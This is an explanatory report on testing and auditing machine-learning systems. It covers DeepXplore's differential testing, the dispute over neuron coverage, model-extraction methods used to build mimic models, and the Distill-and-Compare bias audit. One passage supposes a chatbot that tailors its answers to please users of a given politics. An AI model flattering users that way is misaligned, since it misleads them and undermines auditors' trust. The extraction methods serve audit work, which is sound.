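Differential testing compares systems that do the same job, and it began with ordinary software. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. Two compilers for the same language should produce programs that behave alike from the same code, because the language's specification defines what each line means. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that if implementations of one specification produce different outputs for the same input, at least one of them has a bug. Testers have used the method on PDF viewers, spaceflight software and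 the code that checks whether a website's security certificate is valid.

Researchers then applied it to the software that builds and runs learned models. Zhang, Harman and colleagues report that a comparison of seven implementations of naive Bayes, a simple classification method, exposed 16 faults. A tool called CRADLE ran 30 trained networks on three deep-learning libraries and found 104 inconsistencies and 12 bugs.

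But two correct programs can also give different results. In *Differential testing for machine learning*, Herbold and Tunkel (2022) compared classification algorithms from four popular libraries, using matching settings and the same data. The outputs differed so often that the researchers couldn't pick out likely bugs. Only a lenient test, which counted only statistically significant differences in the predicted classes, avoided raising too many alarms.

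Comparing the learned models themselves is even harder because they have no shared specification. Two credit models trained on different loans will naturally give somewhat different scores. The comparison works best when the task has a single right answer, such as whether a picture shows a car.

### How DeepXplore searched for disagreements

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was the first tool to use differential testing on trained neural networks. It tested three networks for each of five tasks: reading handwritten digits, recognising objects in photographs, steering a car, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. For each task, it searched for inputs that would make the three networks disagree. The search followed the networks' gradients, so it needed white-box access to every network.

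The search starts with a seed, an ordinary input that all the networks classify in the same way. Suppose they all classify a photograph as a car. Nobody has to confirm that it shows one. The program picks one network at random and changes the image so that this network becomes less confident in "car" while the others stay confident. It also picks a neuron that no earlier test has activated and tries to activate it. A neuron is one of the small computing units in a network, and it counts as activated when its output exceeds a chosen threshold. The program combines these aims in one objective, which it tries to make as large as possible:

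objective(x) = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ × Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ × fₙ(x)

Here x is the image and c is the class that the networks agreed on. Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k gives to that class, and j is the network chosen to disagree. The first term adds up the other networks' confidence in "car", and the second subtracts network j's. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of the unused neuron. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

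Suppose the other two networks give "car" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, network j gives 0.85, and the neuron's output is 0.2. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1, the objective is 0.90 + 0.80 − 0.85 + 0.02 = 0.87. After some changes to the image, the two networks give 0.85 and 0.75, network j gives 0.30, and the neuron's output is 0.5. The objective rises to 1.35, and network j no longer classifies the image as a car.

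To get there, the program uses gradient ascent, which follows the gradient of this objective instead of the gradient of one model's error:

new x = x + s × gradient of the objective with respect to x

The number s sets the step size. The program repeats the step until the networks' answers differ. It then saves the input, records which neurons the input activated, and moves on to the next seed.

An unconstrained search could produce meaningless noise, so Pei and colleagues adjusted the gradient before each step to keep the inputs realistic. Under the lighting constraint, the program could only brighten or darken the whole image evenly. Other constraints let it cover part of the image with one small rectangle, or add tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. With Android malware, it could add entries to the file that lists an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so that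 the app would keep working.

The best-known result came from a network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 self-driving design. It correctly steered left on a recorded image of a bend, but when DeepXplore darkened the image slightly, it steered right, which would have sent a car into the guardrail. An auditor could have caught the same error with a metamorphic relation and a single network, by darkening many images and checking whether the steering changed. Having other networks to compare made it safer to try large, visible changes, because if a change had hidden the road altogether, they would probably have changed their answers too.

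DeepXplore found thousands of disagreements among the 15 networks, and each took about a second on average to produce on a laptop. An hour's search would therefore yield about 3,600 cases, which would take a person about 30 hours to check at half a minute each. DeepXplore's inputs covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of randomly chosen inputs and 33.2% more than ordinary adversarial images. The researchers also retrained three small digit-reading networks with 100 of the new inputs added to the training data. They had no correct labels for these inputs, so they used the answer that most of the networks gave. Accuracy improved by up to 3% more than with random or adversarial inputs.

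Pei and colleagues treated the disagreements between networks as errors. Sekhon and Fleming (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran the published code on handwritten digits and found that this rule flagged some inputs the system had handled correctly and missed some failures because all the networks had given the same wrong label. Pei and colleagues had acknowledged that DeepXplore cannot find errors that every network shares, but they thought such errors were unlikely among independently built networks.

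The networks must also differ enough for the search to find disagreements. When the training sets of two digit-reading networks differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616 steps on average, and with 10,000 it needed 257.

### The dispute over neuron coverage

The part of DeepXplore that rewards unused neurons has aged worse than the part that rewards disagreement. Pei and colleagues based it on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is useful because a bug stays hidden if no test ever runs the line that contains it. It reveals almost nothing about a neural network, which runs the same code for every input. Ten random inputs ran all the code of each of the 15 networks but activated at most about a third of the neurons. Pei and colleagues therefore proposed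 a different measure:

neuron coverage = neurons activated by at least one test input ÷ all neurons

The researchers had only weak evidence that the coverage term improved the search. In three runs on handwritten digits, it raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements found by 10% to 14%. The researchers argued that the remaining inputs were more diverse and so exposed a wider range of faults. But they measured diversity by how much the pixels differed from the seed image, and a bigger change to an image doesn't necessarily reveal a different fault.

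Critics soon found more serious problems with neuron coverage. Sekhon and Fleming needed only two inputs to reach 100% neuron coverage of one small network, and those inputs missed many failures. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the faults credited to high coverage were more likely found because of the adversarial search that produced the inputs. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title.

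*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found that pursuing higher neuron coverage produced tests that detected fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower set of answers. A replication study, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), found that searches guided by gradients uncovered more failures than those guided by coverage.

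Supporters responded with finer measures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen, including some that divide each neuron's range of outputs into sections and others that apply to whole layers. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), by Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, is a critical review of a leading layer-based measure, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) extends the debate to language models. If a developer reports that its tests reached 95% neuron coverage, an auditor should treat the figure as weak evidence that the tests were thorough.

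### Differential testing in 2025 and 2026

Recent differential testing often compares language models, whose answers can differ without any of them being wrong. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value, took the larger of the two, and counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. For example, a request would just reach that threshold if six answers scored 5 and six scored 2. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000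 produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

To check whether the disagreements pointed to faults, the researchers used another oracle, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. Three language models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five failed on 5.1% of the requests that had divided them most, compared with 1.1% of randomly chosen requests. Disagreement therefore helped the researchers find faults, but the fault was often in the document, whose principles sometimes contradicted each other.

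The judging rule also made a large difference. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. In one sample of high-disagreement requests, all five models failed on 9.7% of requests by majority vote and on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

A cheaper method doesn't require the second model to write an answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how surprising the second model finds the first model's answer. (Suman Jana was also one of DeepXplore's creators.) A language model gives a probability to each token, or piece of text, that might come next. The measure, called cross-model perplexity, is:

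perplexity = exp(−average of log p over the answer's tokens)

Here p is the probability that the second model gives to each token of the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10, the same as if each token had a probability of 0.1. When asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, one model answered 1942. The correct year is 1941, and a second model gave 1942 a low probability.

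On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty. The first model's uncertainty worked better on some tests of factual recall, and all the models were small. The method suits outside auditors because they need only black-box access to the audited system and can get the probabilities from their own reference model.

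Other researchers compare versions of a single model. Companies often run a model with less precise numbers to save computing power. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that searches for text to add to a request so that the less precise version behaves differently from the original. The search is similar to DeepXplore's, except that DeepXplore compares separately trained networks.

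Disagreements can also turn up by accident. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test system whose developers tried a second model to save money. The second model's output differed from the first's on one item, which exposed a faulty translation that had passed earlier checks. The paper treats disagreement as strong evidence that a case deserves a look, but agreement as weak evidence that an output is correct, because models share training data.

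### What a disagreement proves

If a question has only one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one of them is wrong. This doesn't hold for questions with several good answers. For example, two careful drivers may pass an obstacle on different sides, and two lenders may reasonably charge the same applicant different rates.

Even when a question has a single right answer, a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong, and an auditor can easily blame the audited system too quickly. Suppose an auditor puts 10,000 yes-or-no questions to a system that is right 95% of the time and to a reference model that is right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The audited system alone will be wrong on 400 questions and the reference model alone on 1,900, so the audited system will be right in 83% of their 2,300 disagreements. Both will be wrong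 on another 100 questions, and the comparison won't reveal these errors because the two models will give the same answer.

A third model can break the tie, as in DeepXplore's majority vote, but two models with the same flaw can outvote a correct one. The auditor in this example has narrowed 10,000 questions to 2,300, but still needs a person, a recorded outcome or some other independent check to find the 400 that count against the audited system.

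## How is a reference model built?

Before building a reference model, an auditor has to decide whether it should match the truth or the audited system's outputs, mistakes included. Matching the truth can expose the system's mistakes, while matching its outputs can help explain how it works. The auditor's access then limits the choice of methods, because some require the developer's code and data while others need only public records.

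### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

The clearest definitions come from research on theft. In a model extraction attack, someone sends queries to a company's model and uses the answers to make a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish the goals an attacker might have, and an auditor may have the same ones. Let A(x) be the audited system's output for an input x, R(x) the reference model's output, and y the truth:

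accuracy = probability that R(x) = y, for cases (x, y) drawn from the task

fidelity = probability that R(x) = A(x), for inputs x drawn from a chosen set

functional equivalence: R(x) = A(x) for every possible input x

Suppose a lender's system predicts whether five borrowers will repay. The auditor has a mimic model trained on the system's outputs and an outcome model trained on records of whether earlier borrowers repaid.

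| Borrower | What happened | Audited system | Mimic model | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repaid | Repay | Repay | Repay |
| 2 | Repaid | Default | Default | Repay |
| 3 | Defaulted | Default | Default | Default |
| 4 | Defaulted | Repay | Repay | Default |
| 5 | Repaid | Repay | Repay | Repay |

The mimic has 100% fidelity but only 60% accuracy, because it repeats the system's mistakes about borrowers 2 and 4. The outcome model predicts all five outcomes correctly, so it disagrees with the system about those two borrowers and has 60% fidelity. When a sixth borrower applies with large savings and no income, the system predicts repayment and the mimic predicts default. The mimic and the system are therefore not functionally equivalent, even though they agreed on the first five borrowers.

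High accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity. If the system and a reference model each answer 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, they may agree on anywhere from 90% to 100% of the questions, depending on how much their mistakes overlap.

Jagielski and colleagues count two outputs as matching if both models predict the same class. That test is too coarse for a lender that uses the predictions to set prices. A mimic could match the system's predictions of who will repay and still rate every borrower's risk two percentage points lower than the system does. The auditor of such a system should count two scores as matching only if they fall within a stated distance of each other.

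### The limits of copying

Nobody can recover a network's exact weights from its outputs alone. In a common type of network, doubling the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out of it leaves the behaviour unchanged, so many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. An outsider can at best build a functionally equivalent network, which gives the same output as the original for every input.

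Even that is usually infeasible. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks can have their distinctive behaviour confined to a tiny region of the possible inputs, so a copier may have to search almost everywhere to find it. For one such network, with 12 hidden neurons and inputs that take 256 values each, the search needs on the order of 256⁴ queries, or about four billion. Testing whether two networks always agree is NP-hard even with the weights of both, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

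The researchers did recover networks with a single hidden layer. Each neuron in these networks outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, after which its output rises in a straight line. As the copier changes the network's input steadily in one direction, the network's output follows a straight line that bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. The change in slope at a bend reveals that neuron's weights, except for their sign. After finding every neuron and working out the signs, the copier can calculate the last layer with ordinary algebra. The method needs raw outputs at very high numerical precision, which a lender's website, for example, would not show.

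Copies made by training fall short instead because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a classifier that sorts small pictures of clothing, using the classifier's own answers as labels. The copies gave the same answer as the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images. Giving a copy the same starting weights and data order as the original raised agreement only to 93.7%, because the hardware's arithmetic also varies slightly between runs.

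Fidelity fell to 67.1% on images altered to fool the original and to 60.2% on random noise. Fidelity on ordinary cases is therefore a poor guide to fidelity on the inputs that adversarial testing produces, and an auditor who plans to use a mimic on unusual cases should measure its fidelity on those too.

### Rebuilding from documentation

An auditor who can't use a system at all can sometimes rebuild it from its description. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) gives the example of La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group that in 2023 audited the model France's family allowance fund used to detect fraud. The group knew the model's objective function but could not query it and had no labelled cases. It built a replica and ran invented profiles of typical claimants through it.

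Such a replica can show what the documented design would mean for, say, a single parent with an irregular income. The agency may not be running that design, though, because it may have updated the model since, or the documents may leave out a step.

An auditor who has no real outputs from the system can't hold any out to measure the replica's fidelity. The auditor can instead ask people to share the decisions they received, then enter their details into the replica and count the matches. People who volunteer may have unusual cases, so this is a rough check, but it can catch a replica that is badly wrong.

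### Retraining with the developer's data and code

*Auditing AI* lists four things an auditor might ask for: the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model and the trained model. An auditor with all four could recreate the entire system, which developers would like to prevent.

The auditor retrains a system by running the developer's code on the developer's data with the same settings, then compares the new model with the deployed one on cases that were in neither model's training data. A large difference suggests that the developer's account of the system is wrong or incomplete. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers may spend weeks or months choosing the settings for further training of a model. An auditor without those settings would have to repeat that work.

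Training involves randomness, so the auditor needs several retrained copies. Suppose ten copies agree with one another on 93% of held-out cases. If they agree with the deployed model on 92%, the small difference needs no explanation. If they agree with it on only 80%, the developer has probably changed something that the documents don't mention.

Agreement between a retrained model and the original confirms the developer's account, but the two are likely to make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. Retraining is more informative when the auditor deliberately changes something. Relman Colfax did this with Upstart's model by dropping some input variables and measuring the effect on accuracy and on the racial gap in approvals.

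Retraining a large language model from scratch would cost far more than most auditors can pay. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a cheaper check for organisations that hire an outside service to fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further). The service keeps sealed records of the training, and the auditor re-runs selected stretches to see whether they match the records. The auditor needs the same versions of the model and data, and compatible hardware and software. The service must also hand over saved states of the model and some of the training data. A match shows that the service did the training it recorded, but the auditor still has to test how the finished model behaves.

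Developers may refuse to let data or weights leave their servers. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal to give auditors mock versions of the model and data. Auditors would write their tests on the mock versions, then submit the tests to run on the real ones. An auditor could specify a retraining experiment the same way. Casper and colleagues also suggest hosting auditors in a secure room at the developer's offices, which they compare to on-site inspections of nuclear facilities.

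### Training a mimic on outputs

A mimic model requires only black-box access, or a set of recorded inputs and outputs. The auditor collects inputs that resemble those the system receives in use, submits them and records the outputs. The auditor sets some of these cases aside, trains a model on the rest, and measures fidelity on the ones set aside. During training, the program adjusts the mimic to reduce a loss for each input:

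loss = −Σₖ A(x)ₖ × log R(x)ₖ

Here A(x)ₖ is the probability that the audited system assigns to class k, and R(x)ₖ is the mimic's probability for the same class. If the system gives a borrower a 70% chance of repaying and the mimic gives 60%, the loss is 0.632. It falls to its minimum of 0.611 when the mimic also gives 70%. A system that returns only "approve" or "refuse" gives the auditor less information per query, so the auditor will usually need more queries.

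The number of queries needed depends heavily on the method. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. An ordinary mimic matched it on 53.6% of test images after 250 queries and 87.4% after 4,000. A second method, which also learned from photographs the researchers had not submitted to the classifier, reached 88.8% after 250 queries and 94.0% after 4,000. The testers of Upstart sent it 26 rate requests, far too few to build a mimic.

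An auditor can easily overestimate what a high fidelity figure shows. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied a large classifier that its developers had trained on a billion Instagram images. They submitted about 1.3 million public photographs to it and trained a network on its answers. On a measure that allowed five guesses per image, the network's fidelity was 96.2%. But when they trained the same type of network on the photographs' ordinary labels, without querying the classifier, its fidelity was 95.1%. Most of the agreement came from both models being good at the task. An auditor should therefore compare a mimic's fidelity with that of a model trained only on ordinary labels to find out how much the mimic has learned about the system itself.

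A mimic is useful mainly for studying the system. If it is a simple model, such as a short list of weighted factors, an auditor can read it, form a theory of which inputs matter, and test that theory on the real system. Differences between the mimic's outputs and the system's can't reveal the system's errors, because they only show where the copying failed. Some audits therefore pair a mimic with an outcome model, as in the Distill-and-Compare method. A readable mimic may also leave out the system's unfair behavior, which a company could exploit when defending its system.

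### Training on outcomes

To build an outcome model, the auditor needs records of individual cases that include both the inputs and what happened later. The auditor needs to query the audited system only afterwards, to compare it with the outcome model. The records may come from a source other than the audited system, which makes the outcome model more independent.

The auditor first defines the outcome the reference model will predict, matching it to the one the audited system predicts. If the system predicts default within three years and the reference model predicts a missed payment within one, the two will often disagree without either being wrong. The auditor then trains the reference model on older cases and holds out newer ones, because a lender also uses its model on people who apply after training ends. The auditor measures the accuracy of both the reference model and the audited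 system on the held-out cases. If the reference model is much less accurate, most of its disagreements with the system will be its own mistakes.

When the outcome model is at least as accurate as the audited system, it can show that better or fairer predictions were possible from the same information. But the auditor should be suspicious of its training data. Upstart had repayment records only for people it had approved. Data on reoffending usually record arrests, so a group that the police watch more closely will appear to reoffend more often. An outcome model trained on such data learns the bias, and testing it on held-out cases from the same source won't reveal the problem.

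### A simple baseline

The simplest reference model is a rule with few inputs or none. It takes little time to build and needs only outcome data. Comparing the audited system with it shows how much the system's complexity adds.

One dataset that Zaccour and colleagues used covers 25,835 people released on parole in the US state of Georgia, of whom 14,904 reoffended within three years. A rule that predicts reoffending for everyone would be right 58% of the time. The researchers' machine-learning model was right 68% of the time, only ten percentage points more than this rule, which uses no inputs. The rule would also flag Black and white parolees at the same rate, but it would be useless for deciding whom to release because it flags everyone. An auditor should therefore judge a baseline on accuracy and fairness together.

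A more informative baseline might use two or three inputs that experts already trust, such as a borrower's missed payments and total debt. If it is as accurate as the audited system on held-out cases, the developer has to explain why the system needs its other inputs, especially any linked to race or sex. Auditors can learn much less from individual cases where the two disagree, because a rule with so few inputs will miss many factors that the system legitimately uses.

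### What each level of access permits

*Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) divides the auditor's access into seven phases. It mentions baseline and alternative models starting in the fourth phase, retraining starting in the fifth, and refitting the model to its true training objective starting in the sixth. The other entries in the table's last column follow from what the auditor has at each phase.

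| Phase | What the auditor has | Reference model this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists and information about development | A rebuild from documentation |
| 2. Model access | Queries with invented inputs | A mimic trained on invented cases |
| 3. Input access | Queries with the inputs used to train and check the model | A mimic trained on realistic cases |
| 4. Output access | The real outcomes for those inputs | An outcome model or simple baseline |
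| 5. Parameter control | The ability to change the model's parameters | A retrained version of the system |
| 6. Learning objective | Knowledge of what training optimised | A version refitted to the same objective |
| 7. White box | Everything, including the architecture | A full reconstruction |

The scheme assumes that the developer grants access one phase at a time. Auditors often get their data in other ways, and what they get may not fit any phase. ProPublica's journalists obtained COMPAS scores and individual records through a public records request but could not query the tool. Researchers who studied a risk tool used by US immigration authorities got their data through court orders. Both groups had outputs and outcomes, a combination that most auditors at the second phase lack.

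Casper and colleagues explain why black-box access, and therefore any mimic built from it, can support only some conclusions. Queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can rule failures out without further assumptions. Queries also can't separate the effects of a system's parts. If a chatbot has a filter that blocks some of its answers, a mimic learns the combined behaviour of the model and the filter, so an auditor couldn't use it to predict how the chatbot would behave without the filter.

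Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot adjusts its answers to please conservative or liberal users. Using only queries, the auditor can only collect examples and look for a pattern. With white-box access, the auditor could also train a second program to guess the user's politics from the chatbot's internal activity. If that program did no better than chance, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics, although such methods are still imperfect.

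According to Casper and colleagues, Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. That is reasonable for performance on typical cases, since source code reveals little about a trained model's accuracy. But auditing inputs and outputs doesn't help an auditor who wants to know why the system fails or to retrain it without a disputed variable.

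### Simulated audits at three levels of access

Zaccour and colleagues tested how much an auditor loses with less access. They trained one model on the Georgia parole data and a second to predict health insurance status, using data on 221,702 low-income New Yorkers. In each simulation, they set aside 30% of the data for the audit and used full information to measure the gap between racial groups. They then checked how often an auditor with poorer information would get an estimate within the full audit's range.

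At the first level, the auditor received only totals for each group, such as how many people the model had wrongly flagged. At the second, the auditor received individual records with the model's outputs. At the third, which tested replication, the auditor received individual records without outputs but knew the model's type and training settings. The auditor then trained a copy on 70% of the records and measured the gap between groups on the rest.

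Totals worked well, even after the researchers added random noise to protect people's privacy. Dutch investigators had only such totals in 2021 when they examined a childcare benefits fraud model, and their analysis still served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings. But an auditor who has only totals can't investigate causes.

With individual records, smaller samples were more likely to show the wrong group as disadvantaged. When the true gap was seven percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people and 25% of samples of 500.

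Replication was as reliable as auditing the real outputs when both audits measured the gap on the same number of people. But retraining uses up most of the records. In the parole case, the auditor needed roughly 20,000 records instead of 7,750 (about 160% more) to reach a similar result.

Incomplete data also reduced the accuracy of audits based on a replica more than those based on the real outputs. When the researchers deleted 1% of the disadvantaged group's values for the five most important inputs, an average of 72% of estimates based on the real outputs stayed within the full audit's range, compared with 25% of those based on a replica. In cases with a large racial gap, removing even the least important input left fewer than 1% of the replicas' estimates in range.

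That last result may exaggerate the problem. Zaccour and colleagues created a large gap by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. The gap therefore depended on one model's predictions, so a replica with slightly different predictions would show a smaller one. A real disparity that comes from the training data might shrink less after retraining.

In other respects the simulations favored replication, because the auditor knew the exact type of model and had records from the same population. The researchers warn that replication is likely to mislead in less ideal conditions, and they want regulators to prioritize access to real outputs. They also found that synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records, tended to hide disparities. One widely used generator made every model look fair. An auditor who trains a replica on such data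 could easily clear a biased system.

### Public auditors and financial supervisors

Some official auditors already recommend building reference models. In November 2020 (AI Standards Hub, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, 2020), the national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a white paper on auditing machine learning in government. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, from the German audit office (the Bundesrechnungshof), calls it the first internationally agreed white paper on the subject. The five offices' paper includes a catalogue of suggested audits based on risk, and an online tool that turns the catalogue into questionnaires.

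Beckstrom's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* summarises the approach for Norway's audit office. Auditors check whether an agency documented its model, including the code, hardware and software, well enough for someone else to reproduce it. They can also train other models and compare them with the one the agency chose, particularly if that model is hard to explain. Auditors also check whether the model treats groups similarly and whether the agency tested it on its training data, which would inflate its measured performance.

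Not every audit office can do this. *How to audit artificial intelligence models*, from the UK's National Audit Office, says auditors need to understand common programming languages and have a basic knowledge of cloud computing. The office also noted that it had seen few machine-learning models used in government decisions. Agencies may also struggle, because many rely on outside suppliers and adopt models without knowing how to maintain them.

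Much more guidance has appeared since then, including a second version of the Dutch audit office's framework in 2024. But Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, found no standard requirements for auditing AI in the public sector.

*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020) proposed a two-part audit for France's financial supervisor, the ACPR. One part examines code, data and documentation. The other treats the algorithm as a black box and tests it against challenger models and benchmark datasets. The auditor, not the bank, selects these models and datasets. This would avoid the weakness of Upstart's comparison, which used a traditional model that Upstart had designed itself. The document was a proposal for public consultation, based on workshops with financial companies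 that volunteered.

American bank supervisors treat benchmarking against other models as optional. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk since 2011, with the letter SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists benchmarking as one way to check whether a model's design is sound. It suggests benchmarking or measures of interpretability where examining the model's theory would be less practical. The guidance describes comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes under a separate heading.

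Banks don't have to follow SR 26-2, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because both are new and changing quickly, so a bank that uses a language model to read loan files has to work out its own controls. Under the guidance, someone should validate a model bought from a vendor even if the bank never sees its code or data. A reference model is especially useful in that case because the bank can train one on its own customers' outcomes, without the vendor's help.

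### Contracts that forbid copying

An auditor who builds a mimic sends the same kinds of queries as a thief, and companies write their terms of service with thieves in mind. OpenAI's terms have long barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic's have a similar restriction. Terms of service also commonly forbid reverse engineering. A mimic built only for an audit doesn't compete with anything, so a court might decide that a ban on competing models doesn't cover it. But the auditor would risk the court deciding otherwise, and the company could suspend the auditor's account long before any ruling.

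Zaccour and colleagues report that outside auditors routinely risk legal retaliation from companies. For example, AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, abandoned its study of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from the platform's owner. Such pressure can harm the public, since outsiders made some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic harm, according to *Outsider Oversight* (2022).

In 2024 researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed a "safe harbour" for people who test AI systems in good faith. Developers would promise not to sue these testers or suspend their accounts if the testers followed rules such as reporting vulnerabilities responsibly. The proposal would protect adversarial testing better than replication, because a company could welcome reports of harmful outputs and still object to someone training a copy of its model.

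European law offers firmer protection, but only for some systems. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to give approved researchers access to data and to justify any refusal. It doesn't cover lenders or welfare agencies. In Britain, a group of regulators has suggested a secure facility run by a third party, where companies could share their algorithms with outside examiners.

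Until such protections exist more widely, the choice of reference model affects an auditor's legal risk. Training a mimic on queries carries the most risk, because the auditor usually has to accept the company's terms of service to query the system. An outcome model trained on public records doesn't use the company's outputs. Auditors who collect past decisions from the people who received them may also avoid the terms of service, but must then comply with data protection law.

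## What does comparing a copied score with real outcomes show?

Comparing a copy of a score with real outcomes shows which kinds of people the score rates as riskier, or safer, than their later behaviour supports. The comparison can explain the difference only if the auditor also has the information that went into the score. Tan, Caruana and colleagues tried the method on four scores in *Distill-and-Compare* (2018): COMPAS, which predicts reoffending; the loan grades of Lending Club, an online lender; a Chicago police score for the chance of being involved in a shooting; and a simple score for whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon.

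The method suits auditors who have records but cannot query the system. Each record must include the person's score, what happened later and at least some of the facts behind the score. ProPublica's journalists got such records for COMPAS from Broward County in Florida, not from Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS and now trades as equivant. Records like these may cover different people from those used to develop the original score, and they may lack some of its inputs. Missing inputs turned out to be a serious problem with the COMPAS data.

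### Two models trained on the same records

The auditor first trains a mimic model on the recorded scores. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

mimic loss = (1 ÷ T) × Σ (S(x) − Ŝ(x))²

Here S(x) is a person's recorded score, Ŝ(x) is the mimic's estimate of it, and T is the number of people. If the recorded score is 7 and the mimic gives 5, that person adds 4 to the sum. The auditor then trains an outcome model on the same people and the same inputs, with a different loss:

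outcome loss = −(1 ÷ T) × Σ [O(x) × log P(x) + (1 − O(x)) × log(1 − P(x))]

O(x) is 1 if the person reoffended (or defaulted) and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability the model gave that event. For someone who reoffended, a prediction of 70% adds 0.36 to the sum and a prediction of 30% adds 1.20.

Both models must have the same form, and that form must let the auditor see what each input contributes. Tan and colleagues used a generalised additive model, which adds up separate contributions:

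prediction = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The constant h₀ is the starting point, hᵢ is a curve showing how the prediction changes with input i, and hᵢⱼ is an optional term for the combined effect of inputs i and j. In the outcome model, these terms add up to the log odds of the event, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is its probability. Suppose the starting point is −0.5, being 25 years old adds 0.4, and three prior offences add 0.3. The total is 0.2, which corresponds to a probability of 55%.

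Because the contributions add up, the auditor can subtract one model's curve for age from the other's. Random forests and neural networks have no such curves. If the mimic were linear and the outcome model flexible, they might differ only because of their forms. When both models share the same form, records and inputs, a difference is more likely to come from the score.

The models being compared also have to be flexible enough in form. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting Bias in Black-Box Models Using Transparent Model Distillation*, repeated the COMPAS comparison with linear and logistic regression, which give age a single weight. These models showed no difference for age, although the curves had shown one among the youngest defendants.

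### Calibration and subtraction

Before subtracting, the auditor has to put the score and the outcomes on a common scale. On the Chicago police score, which runs from 0 to 500, risk hardly rose with the score below about 350 but rose sharply above it. A mimic of the raw score would learn large differences between people who scored 100 and 300, even though their real risk was almost the same. Tan and colleagues suggest that the police may have stretched part of the scale on purpose, or that the released records differ from those used to compute the score.

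To fix this, they replaced the Chicago and Lending Club scores with transformed ones that keep people in the same order but rise linearly with the log odds of the outcome. COMPAS and the weapon score already had a roughly linear relationship with the log odds. This step assumes that each score level corresponds to the risk observed in the outcomes, so the method cannot detect a score that overstates everyone's risk. It can only find inputs to which the score gives too much or too little weight.

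The auditor then calculates the difference for each value of each input, with a 95% confidence interval:

difference = mimic's contribution − outcome model's contribution

interval = difference ± 1.96 × √(Var(mimic) + Var(outcome) − 2 × Cov(mimic, outcome))

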